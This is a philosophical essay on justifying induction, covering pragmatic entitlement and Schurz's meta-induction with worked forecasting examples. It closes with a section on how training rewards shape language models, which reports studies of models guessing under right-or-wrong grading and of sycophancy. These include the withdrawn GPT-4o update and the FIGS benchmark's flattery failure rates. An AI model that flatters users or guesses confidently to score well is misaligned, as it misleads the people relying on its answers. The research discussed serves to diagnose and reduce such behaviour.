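A method is ineffective for a thinker if she cannot succeed by using it. The second condition therefore allows that other methods might work, as long as this one would too. Success means doing well enough to make the project worthwhile, so an explainer may succeed while leaving many things unexplained. What is "possible" depends on what people like us can do in circumstances fairly close to our own, so it doesn't matter if a moment of mystical contemplation explains everything in some remote world. "Prima facie" means that other considerations may still defeat the justification.

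The table applies the conditions to the project of explaining and predicting the world.

| Method | Can its user succeed by using it? | Is success impossible if it is ineffective? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference to the best explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Wishful thinking | No | No |
| Reading omens | No | No |
| Counter-induction, for people with no other method | No | Yes |

Someone who believes whatever she would like to be true will explain very little, because most facts don't depend on her wishes. She could also succeed by looking for evidence instead. The sailor can't predict storms from gulls if the two are unconnected, and he could predict them better by watching the sky. Omen-reading also probably isn't a basic method for him. He inferred the omen from two storms, so it needs inductive support, and a full log of his voyages would not provide it. Counter-induction offers no hope of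 success, even to a community that has only ever used it and might have no hope without it. Enoch and Schechter call this community's situation extremely bad epistemic luck.

These results are attractive, but they don't quite follow from the conditions. Enoch and Schechter argue only that meeting the conditions is enough for justification, and say that it is perhaps also necessary. If it isn't necessary, a method that fails both conditions might still be justified in some other way.

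Much also depends on which projects reason requires. Suppose it required people to carry on with their lives after a bereavement, and the widow who hears her husband on the stairs could not do so unless she believed whatever consoled her. Her wishful thinking would then seem to meet both conditions. Enoch and Schechter would presumably deny that reason requires any project that makes wishful thinking indispensable. But they also suspect that nobody can explain in more basic terms what makes a project required, so they have little to say to someone who disagrees about which projects are.

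Enoch and Schechter deal more successfully with bribes and threats. Suppose a powerful being will ruin your attempts to understand the world unless you adopt some silly method. If you adopt it because of the threat, you have reasoned your way to it, so it isn't basic for you. If you were already using it, you still don't succeed *by* using it, since your success is a side effect of pleasing the being. They admit that someone might construct a stranger case in which a silly method really did explain things and nothing else could, and they would accept that the method was justified there.

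They are less troubled than Reichenbach was by rival rules because their claim is weaker. They accept that someone with slightly different standards for a good explanation is prima facie justified too. A crazy method, such as always inferring the *third worst* explanation, fails their first condition. They conjecture that no method is both close enough to ours to be workable and crazy enough to count against their view.

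The sailor's correction may be such a method. Suppose he adds 24/*n* only when he thinks about gulls and uses ordinary induction about everything else. He would explain and plan well enough overall, since success doesn't have to be perfect. One could reply that this is not a genuine method, but a person can grow up with a special rule for one subject. One could also reply that his other methods defeat it, but Enoch and Schechter themselves say that a crazy method should not have even prima facie justification.

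### Does being indispensable make a method epistemically justified?

A justification that depends on what a project needs looks pragmatic, and Enoch and Schechter have two main answers to this. They say that their account explains why a basic method is justified, and that the person using the method need not have this explanation in mind. Someone who sees footprints in the snow and infers that a person walked there is thinking about the snow, not about what her project needs. They also point out that they require much more than usefulness. The method has to be indispensable to a project that reason demands, not merely one that somebody values.

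McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, are not satisfied. Like Qu, they use the case of a demon's threat, which can give someone an overwhelming moral reason to believe a falsehood but no epistemic justification for it. They explain this by a principle they call Truth-Directedness, according to which whatever makes a basic source of justification a good one must include some positive connection between that source and the truth of the beliefs it supports. They leave open whether the connection is reliability, responsible pursuit of the truth or something else.

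Their target is a version of the account that Enoch published in 2011. He argued that people can't deliberate properly about what to do unless they believe in ethical facts, that reason requires them to deliberate, and that they are therefore epistemically justified in believing that there are such facts. McPherson and Plunkett reply with several cases:

- Sally and an artificial intelligence called Sparky have the same evidence, memories and powers of reasoning, but Sparky can't deliberate about what to do. On Enoch's account, Sally has some justification for believing in ethical facts that Sparky lacks, though nothing about her evidence is better.
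- A demon secretly switches off Declan's ability to deliberate. Declan seems to become less justified in believing in ethical facts, and presumably becomes more justified again when the demon switches it back on.
- Marjorie has strong evidence that her decisions never affect what she does. Deliberating would be pointless if that were so, and she therefore gains some justification for believing that her decisions do have effects, which her evidence then has to outweigh.

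Marjorie's case is the most damaging of these because whether her decisions move her limbs is an ordinary question of cause and effect. Her need for a particular answer doesn't make that answer any more likely to be true, just as the sailor's fear doesn't affect the weather.

McPherson and Plunkett also think that truth better explains what is wrong with reading tea leaves. It seems much more to the point that the leaves have no connection with anyone's future than that no required project depends on reading them. They add that a desperate man might need to trust the leaves to find any meaning in his life, but his need would not make them a better guide.

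In their 2008 account, Enoch and Schechter denied that epistemic justification is concerned only with truth, but they observed that nobody counts as a successful explainer if all her beliefs are obviously wrong. Schechter later went further in *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, where he says that any satisfying account must provide an appropriate connection with truth, so that justified methods are in some sense more likely to reach the truth than unjustified ones.

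This is a good defence of induction and inference to the best explanation, since people can't explain or predict much without getting things right. McPherson and Plunkett accept that a method could be justified because it is indispensable for *explaining* things without violating their principle. The defence works less well for deliberation, because a person can deliberate with great conviction about duties that don't exist. It also changes what the pragmatist has shown, because if the pragmatist excludes wishful thinking on the grounds that explanation and prediction require true beliefs, then the standard includes truth after all, as part of the project's aim.

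### Trusting without evidence

Someone who bets on a method may still be unable to believe its results. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright imagines a person who needs to measure a table but has no idea whether her only tape measure is accurate. If it reads 80 centimetres, she may reasonably work with that figure, but she can't reasonably be confident that the table is that wide while she remains undecided about the tape. Likewise, if Reichenbach gives us only a reason to use induction, we may plan for the sun to rise tomorrow but can't reasonably believe that it will.

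To close this gap, Wright argues that we may be entitled to trust some claims without evidence, such as that nature is fairly uniform and that there is a material world. If we doubted these, we could no longer treat ordinary observations as evidence for anything beyond themselves. He compares an entitlement to a legal or moral right, which people can have without knowing about it. So a small child is entitled to rely on her eyesight before she learns that it can be wrong.

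Wright adapts Reichenbach's table by making trust one of the options. If nature is uniform, someone who trusts induction gains many true and useful beliefs. Someone who doesn't trust it gains few, or gains them while distrusting the method that produced them, which is incoherent. If nature is haphazard, he says, both end up with few true beliefs. We can't start or stop trusting at will, but we can ask whether the trust we already have is the kind it would be rational to choose.

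The last of these comparisons seems too generous to trusting induction. In a haphazard world, the person who trusts induction forms many false beliefs, while the person who suspends judgement avoids them. If avoiding error counts for anything, as James thought it did, trusting induction is no longer at least as good as suspending judgement in both cases. The tape measure raises the same problem again. Its owner could argue that she has nothing to lose by trusting it, because if it is inaccurate she can't learn the table's width anyway.

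The philosophers Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins raise a different objection, that an entitlement is only practical. It may show that we should proceed *as if* nature were uniform, but the sceptic asked whether we have any reason to believe that it is. Wright replies that a reason is pragmatic because it depends on someone's goals, and that these goals can be epistemic. If trusting induction helps us to gain truth and understanding, our reason for trusting it is both pragmatic and epistemic.

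Wright sees that a real entitlement takes more than trust that can be expected to promote our epistemic goals. Suppose a demon offers to teach a mathematician powerful new methods of discovery if she can bring herself to believe Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The belief would serve her epistemic goals very well, but it would break a good rule, which is not to accept a conjecture without proof or other support. Wright therefore adds a second condition, that the trust involved must not compromise any legitimate epistemic standard.

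According to Wright, trust in the uniformity of nature doesn't break any such rule. Anyone who reflects on her evidence has to take something for granted about what counts as evidence for what. If she insisted on evidence for that too, she could never begin. So he thinks demanding evidence for every belief is incoherent, like wishing that everyone could stand at the front of the queue. A sceptic might answer that we could meet the demand by giving up inquiry altogether. Wright replies that a rule with that result is a poor rule for inquirers.

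The second condition would exclude the bribe, the widow's consolation and probably the omen, since people can investigate stairs and gulls without taking ghosts or omens on trust. But like Quanbeck and Worsnip's rule, it relies on standards of evidence and not on benefits alone. It also leaves Wright with what he calls perhaps the greatest remaining problem for his theory: explaining how entitlements differ from prejudices and mere assumptions. The fishing villagers might say that they trust their shrine as everyone else trusts the uniformity of nature. They could inquire into shipwrecks without assuming that the shrine protects boats, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But villagers who have explained every wreck by someone's sin for three hundred years may not see how to inquire without that assumption.

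## Comparing methods by their track records

The villagers could test their shrine without first agreeing on how to explain shipwrecks. They could ask its priest and everyone else who makes such forecasts which boats will come home, and keep count of who is right. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases his defence of induction on this kind of comparison. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) calls the method meta-induction. A meta-inductor predicts by weighting the available methods according to their past success, whatever those methods are. Reichenbach had said that an inductor should copy a clairvoyant who proves reliable, but he couldn't show that the inductor would then do nearly as well as the clairvoyant. Schurz shows this using theorems from machine learning.

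### Weighting the forecasters

The meta-inductor gives every method the same weight at the start, then repeats four steps:

1. Collect a forecast between 0 and 1 from each method.
2. Predict the weighted average of these forecasts.
3. See what happens, and give each method a loss between 0 and 1 for its error.
4. Multiply each method's weight by e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* sets how strongly the weights respond to one result.

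Simply copying whichever method has done best can fail badly. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* describes two methods that always contradict each other and take turns being right. Each is right half the time, but someone who always copies the method that was right last time will be wrong every time. A weighted average of the two would do almost as well as either.

Suppose a harbourmaster wants to know the chance of a storm whenever a gull settles on a mast. One forecaster consults the harbour log, in which one day in ten is stormy, and always says 0.1. The other, the sailor who fears gulls, always says 0.9. The harbourmaster uses squared error as the loss and plans to compare the forecasters over ten sightings, for which a suitable *η* is about 0.74. A storm follows the first sighting but none of the other nine.

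| Gull | Sailor's weight | Combined forecast | Weather | Loss of combined forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.50 | Storm | 0.25 |
| 2nd | 0.64 | 0.62 | Calm | 0.38 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.50 | Calm | 0.25 |
| 4th | 0.36 | 0.38 | Calm | 0.15 |
| 5th | 0.23 | 0.29 | Calm | 0.08 |
| 10th | 0.02 | 0.11 | Calm | 0.01 |

The sailor's forecasts gain weight at first, because the harbourmaster has not decided in advance that gulls are irrelevant, but they soon lose it. Over the ten days, the total loss is 0.90 for the log's forecasts, 7.30 for the sailor's and 1.23 for the combined forecasts. The harbourmaster's average regret, compared with following the log throughout, is therefore about 0.03 per round.

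### The guarantee

Suppose there are *m* methods and the meta-inductor knows she will make *n* predictions. If she sets *η* to √(8 ln *m* / *n*), her average regret is at most √(ln *m* / (2*n*)). With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.034. The bound requires losses that lie between 0 and 1 and are convex, meaning that an average of several forecasts never loses more than the forecasts lose on average. Squared error and distance from the truth both meet these conditions.

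The proof tracks the total weight. If each weight starts at 1, the total starts at *m*. After *n* rounds, the total is at least e^(−*ηB*), the weight of the best method, where *B* is that method's total loss. If the meta-inductor loses *ℓ* in a round, the methods must have lost at least *ℓ* on average, so the logarithm of the total falls by at least *ηℓ* − *η*²/8. Adding up the rounds and rearranging shows that her total loss exceeds *B* by at most (ln *m*)/*η* + *nη*/8. The recommended *η* minimizes this bound, and dividing by *n* gives the bound on her average excess loss per round.

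The proof contains no assumption about the weather. It would hold even if storms came at random, or if a demon watched the harbourmaster's forecasts and chose the weather to make them wrong. Schurz thinks the argument avoids Hume's circle because the guarantee covers every possible future, so nobody has to predict which one will happen.

If she doesn't know how many predictions she will make, she can lower *η* as she goes. Schurz gives a limit of 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*) for that version, or about 0.085 in the same example. The table shows the limit when she knows the number of predictions in advance.

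| Methods | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Including many unreliable methods adds little loss per round if there are enough rounds. But the guarantee is nearly useless to someone who will predict only a few times. For ten methods and a single round, the limit is 1.07, which is more than anyone can lose in one round.

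She also has to hear every method's forecast, including those she gives little weight. She can then see how well the sailor's forecasts do without following them, so she doesn't have to experiment as UCB1 does. And she must be able to average the forecasts, which she can't do if she can only answer yes or no. One of Schurz's solutions is to have a group of meta-inductors divide their answers roughly in proportion to the weights. The group then does nearly as well as the best method, though some of its members may not.

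Finally, the guarantee is only relative to the available methods. If the best of them loses 0.4 per round, the meta-inductor may lose 0.43, and if everyone in the harbour reads omens, she will do about as well as the best omen-reader.

### Which superstitions lose weight

The sailor lost credibility because he forecast each day's weather in advance, and everyone could then see whether he was right. Many superstitions are never tested this way.

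The villagers' priest explains each wreck afterwards by finding that someone aboard had sinned, so he has no forecasts to score unless he names the doomed boats before they sail. The widow who hears her husband on the stairs either makes no forecast or predicts only that the stairs will creak, and that prediction comes true. A clerk who checked the results of Hammurabi's river ordeal against the official record would find no errors, because those results were the official record.

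A prophet who usually agrees with everyone else is also hard to detect with meta-induction, though he won't become an authority either. Suppose one of ten forecasters copies the almanac on 999 of 1,000 days and announces a vision on the other. If he is right that day and the almanac is completely wrong, his weight relative to the almanac's rises by at most 15%. If the reverse happens, it falls by about 13%.

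Scoring every forecast may not rule out a superstitious explanation. If an astronomer believes that angels push the planets exactly as Newton's laws require, her forecasts will do as well as Newton's. Schurz accepts this sort of result. He says that meta-induction can justify believing what Newton's theory predicts about a planet's path, but not believing that gravitational forces are real. To choose between gravity and angels, we would need inference to the best explanation, which requires its own defence.

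### From the mixture to ordinary induction

Hume's problem was about ordinary induction, such as forecasting storms from a log of past storms, so Schurz needs a second step to get there from meta-induction. He says that ordinary inductive methods have so far done better than soothsaying, guesswork and the other available alternatives. Since the mathematics has already justified meta-induction, we may use it to favour ordinary induction based on that record. The justification of meta-induction is a priori, but the second step depends on what has happened, so a different history would have justified a different method.

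Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020) argues that this second step requires a very strong empirical claim about the success of science. If ordinary induction were only slightly ahead, the meta-inductor's forecast could still be far from the inductive one. After a single calm day, for instance, the harbourmaster's forecast is 0.5, while the forecast based on the log is 0.1. Ordinary induction has to be so far ahead that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, according to Sterkenburg, the argument justifies sticking with it only "for now".

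Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, denies that it justifies even that much. She takes the argument to depend on the principle that if one method is justified in some situation, so is using another that gives roughly the same answer there. But suppose a careful scientist and a man flipping a coin both predict rain tomorrow. Their agreement is accidental, so it doesn't make coin-flipping a justified way to forecast rain.

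A defender could reply that the harbourmaster agrees with the log on the tenth day because it has earned 98% of the weight, which a coin would not have done. Henderson anticipates a reply like this. She allows that justification might pass between two methods when they succeed for the same reason, but meta-induction succeeds because it exploits other people's successes, while ordinary induction succeeds, when it does, because the world is regular. If storms suddenly began to follow gulls, the harbourmaster would return to the sailor, even if a rule based on the whole log still gave about 0.1.

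Henderson's objection seems right about the method. It weakens the harbourmaster's forecast less, because she can give 0.11 on the authority of meta-induction without claiming that log-reading is itself justified. Briesen asks why scientists should then try to justify ordinary induction instead of switching to meta-induction. One answer is that meta-induction needs predictions to combine, and somebody has to read the logs to produce them.

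In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) grants the first step, which most earlier critics attacked, but raises what he calls the identification and indetermination problems for the second step.

### Schurz on the distant future

Schurz distinguishes two complaints in Sterkenburg's "for now". The first is that future evidence might overturn the verdict. Schurz agrees, but says this is true of every scientific theory. The second, which he considers a real challenge, is that the harbourmaster has a forecast only for the next gull, whereas people also want to know about gulls ten years from now.

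His answer uses *exchangeability*. Forecasts are exchangeable if they depend only on how often each result has occurred, and not on the order or the dates. Someone who has seen two storms and a calm day would then give the same forecast whichever came first, and the same one for next year as for tomorrow. Schurz proposes running many contests between forecasting methods, with the events in different orders and at different distances into the future. The methods must include a simple frequency rule and, for each possible result, a method that always gives that result a high probability. If tornadoes are going to become much more common in fifty years, the method that always expects tornadoes will beat the frequency rule at long range, and the combined forecasts won't be exchangeable. Schurz concludes that if the combined forecasts are roughly exchangeable in every contest, we may believe that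 the dates don't matter.

Nobody can wait for the results of such long contests, so he allows forecasts of past events, such as ice ages, as long as nobody used those events to design the methods. This is sensible, but it leaves few rounds. Twenty separate forecasts, each fifty years ahead, need a thousand years of records, and with ten methods the guarantee still allows an average regret of up to 0.24.

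Schurz also admits that such tests can't support claims about the infinite future. They might support the claim that all ravens will be black for the next thousand or ten thousand years. Chemists think salt will *always* dissolve in water because they can explain why it dissolves, and that explanation goes beyond anything meta-induction can justify.

### Disputed records

Comparing track records assumes that people agree about what happened. Brian Pitts, a philosopher who has studied religious uses of meta-induction, doubts that they do. According to Schurz, one of Pitts's objections is that meta-induction can't treat clairvoyance as a real possibility and then dismiss it on the evidence, because the usual evidence against clairvoyance is that it conflicts with ordinary induction.

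Herodotus's story about Croesus, the king of Lydia, illustrates the difficulty. Croesus sent messengers to several oracles to ask what he would be doing on the hundredth day after they left. That day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron. The oracle at Delphi described this correctly, so Croesus consulted it about making war on Persia. He was reasoning as a meta-inductor, though from very few rounds. A modern historian will probably reject the story because a priestess couldn't have known what was cooking hundreds of miles away. But the historian is then using ordinary induction to write the track record that was supposed to justify ordinary induction.

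The harbourmaster could face the same problem. Suppose the sailor insists that a storm passed just out of sight on five of the nine calm days. If she accepts his version, she counts six storms, and the same calculation gives him a weight of 0.77 after ten gulls instead of about 0.01.

Schurz replies that he rejects clairvoyance because of its poor record, not because he assumes that ordinary induction works. He counts a report as part of the record only if several independent observers support it, preferably in a test that others can repeat. These are good rules, and he would apply them equally to chemists and prophets. But they exclude most reports of unique events in the distant past, so a believer may feel that they decide the comparison against her in advance.

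Her opponents can still ask her to start a new log with them, in which both sides agree on each day's weather. Their quarrel about the past would then matter less and less. Suppose she is so sure of her oracle that she starts the rival method at a weight of only 1 in 100. With a suitable *η*, her regret compared with that rival is at most √(ln 100 / (2*n*)), or about 0.05 after 1,000 rounds. A new log won't help if she says that oracles no longer speak, or that they don't perform for doubters.

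### New methods and invented ones

The harbourmaster's guarantee covers only how she does relative to the forecasters she already has, but new ones keep arriving. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, a companion to his 2020 paper, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the pool of methods grows. Otherwise, someone who has done as well as every earlier method may have no assurance of doing as well as a new one.

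Schurz answers that the guarantee can be extended to growing pools if they don't grow too fast. Judging by the formula, average regret still disappears as long as ln *m* grows more slowly than *n*. The pool can therefore take in a very large number of new methods, but it can't double every day.

People could, however, invent methods at that rate. There are 2,048 ways to call eleven days in a row stormy or calm. Two of them fit the ten days the harbourmaster has recorded, and they disagree about the eleventh. If she admitted all 2,048 as methods and gave them credit for days before she thought of them, she would learn nothing from the two perfect records. Schurz's condition on past events prevents this by denying credit for forecasting a day whose weather someone used to design the method. The condition is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how people came up with their methods, which a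 list of forecasts and results doesn't show.

### Counting successes

Briesen proposes a simpler repair of Reichenbach's argument. He applies Reichenbach's inductive rule directly to methods, using the share of a method's predictions that have come true to estimate its long-run success rate. A method counts as reliable here if that rate has a limit above, say, 0.8. If one of the methods we test is reliable, the rule will eventually find it, and if none is, no procedure can find one among them. The clairvoyant is not a counterexample to this version, because a reliable clairvoyant by definition has a limiting frequency of success.

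We can then use the rule to see which methods have done well, and Briesen expects ordinary induction to have done best. His version doesn't turn every forecast into a number, and he thinks it can assess methods that produce general laws as well. It is also easier to explain to someone who distrusts science, which he considers an important advantage.

But Briesen acknowledges that his version loses Schurz's guarantee for the short run. It also brings back the rival rules that troubled Reichenbach, since the sailor could now add his 24/*n* to his own success rate and conclude that he is reliable.

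A method can also have a high success rate and still be of little use. Someone who predicts "no storm" every morning in this harbour is right nine times in ten, which passes the test, but she will never warn anyone of a storm. A score for probabilities better distinguishes her from a forecaster who predicts some of the storms.

### What counts as success

Schurz and Briesen both measure success by accuracy. Briesen calls Reichenbach's defence pragmatic because it justifies a decision to use a method, but says its aim, gaining true beliefs, is epistemic. He adds that the defence needs the practical premise that people have to make predictions, because otherwise they might do better to suspend judgement.

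Schurz relies on a similar premise to get from methods to beliefs. He needs it because even the best available method might be barely better than guessing, and a person could then follow it without believing its predictions. He argues that when a person has to act as if she had some credence or other, and meta-induction recommends one as optimal, it is rational for her to adopt that credence. Otherwise she would act on one credence while holding another. This principle answers Wright's worry about the tape measure only for questions that affect what people do, so it gives the widow no reason to change her mind about the stairs.

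The theorem applies to any convex loss between 0 and 1, whether or not it measures truth. So the widow might try to score methods by how well she sleeps, and give most weight to whichever consoles her best. This would be hard, because she can't tell how consoling a belief is until she holds it, whereas the harbourmaster can score the sailor's forecast without believing it. She would have to try one belief after another, as a gambler tries slot machines, and Schurz's guarantee for forecasts would not apply.

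This gives the pragmatist a second reason to score methods by accuracy, besides the bets that reward accurate credences, even if she doesn't value truth for its own sake. She can compare the accuracy of forecasts without first believing any of them.

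## What rewards teach learned systems to infer

The harbourmaster scored her forecasters by accuracy. If she had scored them by how much the sailors enjoyed their forecasts, she would have given more weight to a different forecaster. Engineers make a similar choice when they pick a training objective, which is a rule for scoring a learned system's outputs. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the inference patterns that lead to them tend to last. A training objective is therefore a practical standard for inference, since it favours patterns for the scores they produce.

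Training doesn't justify a pattern of inference, however. If a system infers storms from gulls because this earned reward, we know why it does so, but we can still ask whether anyone should rely on that inference.

Most of the evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. They then train it on examples of good answers, and finally reward it for answers that are correct or that people like.

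### Predicting text

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave probability *q* to the word that comes next, its log loss is −ln *q*. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each word follows.

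These probabilities describe text, not the world. Suppose a collection of sailors' writings contains many sentences that begin "A gull on the mast means", and nine in ten continue with "a storm". A model trained on it gets the lowest loss by giving "a storm" a probability of 0.9, even if storms follow only one gull in ten. *Innovation* (2026) makes the same point about an influential mathematical account of false statements by language models. That account defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training text could produce, so it has no separate notion of truth.

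A model may also produce falsehoods even when all its training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues explain them by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Any model can serve as a recogniser if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test this recogniser on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and it misclassifies a share *m* of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's own statements are then wrong at a rate of at least

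2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if, for example, the things to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is small after pretraining. So if the recogniser can do no better than a coin toss on some birthdays, *m* is about 1/2 and nearly everything the model states about them will be wrong. They also conclude that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

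A rule that rewards accurate probabilities still leads to many false statements. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday can accurately give each date a probability of 1/365, but if it has to produce a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be terrible at predicting text. Log loss doesn't specify how probable a claim must be before the model should assert it.

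### Grading answers right or wrong

After pretraining, developers often grade a model's answers as right or wrong, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and abstaining is better. The table gives the average score of a guess under different penalties.

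| Chance of being right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 | Errors cost 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the first column, any guess with some chance of being right beats saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives only partial credit. They argue that developers who want high scores on these benchmarks will end up with models that guess. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the survey of benchmarks, but a plausible one, since students also tend to guess on exams.

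They propose that testers state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (their paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds). If testers vary the threshold, a model can do well at every threshold only if its answers depend on how likely it is to be right. Similarly, Alice needed an accurate credence in rain once someone could offer her a ticket at any price.

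A model that guesses doesn't need a false belief. It could represent a date as 30% likely and output it anyway, just as the mouse could run from a rustle that was probably not a cat. But the reader sees only the date. If she believes such answers, she will be wrong seven times in ten, while the model still averages 0.3 points per answer. Guessing on an exam also can't be justified as exploration, because the model usually learns nothing useful from it.

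### Adding a reward for honest confidence

A reader can recognise a guess if the model reports how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give each answer with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. They gave it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and *q*² for a wrong one.

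If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model does best by reporting a confidence of *q* = *p*, which earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. A guess with a 30% chance earns 0.09 if the model reports 30% confidence, but −0.4 if it reports certainty. Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Guessing still earns more than silence, but only if the model reports its confidence honestly.

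Not every proper scoring rule works here. If Damani and colleagues had subtracted log loss instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would have earned 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could have earned 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it. This would have earned more than an honest answer whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Log loss rewards accurate confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but it can make a good answer score lower than a deliberately wrong one.

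Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs, and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on similar questions and six other tasks, including mathematics and general knowledge. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

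| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier score hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA but almost eliminated the calibration error. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer and got 63% right would be overconfident by 37 percentage points, which is consistent with the figures in the middle row. Rewarding only right answers also made calibration on the other tasks worse than it was after pretraining.

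A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 63% of its answers right could report 63% confidence in every one. By contrast, when one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer are picked at random, Damani and colleagues' model reports higher confidence in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

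It is also possible to get this result without changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the first one's answers, the calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks. Even with the Brier score, stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks was off by an average of 21 percentage points, an error that could easily mislead someone choosing between two medicines.

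### Rewarding approval

Many questions have no answer key, so developers also reward answers that people prefer. A reply can earn approval by being correct or by telling users that they are right. Researchers call the second of these sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it.

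An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A pragmatist faces the same problem in choosing the period over which to count a belief's benefits. Someone who hears that her business plan is brilliant may click the thumbs-up at once and lose her savings a year later. Counting over a longer period would include that loss, but it wouldn't rule out a flattering falsehood that never caused her any trouble, such as an inflated opinion of her poems.

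Sycophancy is still common in more recent models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations, with another model playing a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. In one, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. The models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, and about a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

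Pulipaka and colleagues also checked whether models acknowledged what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. Telling models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made many replies cold or dismissive. A third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and appropriate warmth. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
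| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

So a model can often comfort someone without agreeing with her. A reply to the widow who hears her husband on the stairs could acknowledge how much she misses him without saying that he is there.

These percentages don't measure how often models flatter people in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues made the scenarios difficult on purpose, and when they had two versions of a scenario, they kept one that had made another test model fail, if either had. They also wrote the third set of instructions with their own scoring rules in mind. An automated judge, which agreed fairly well with human raters, scored the conversations.

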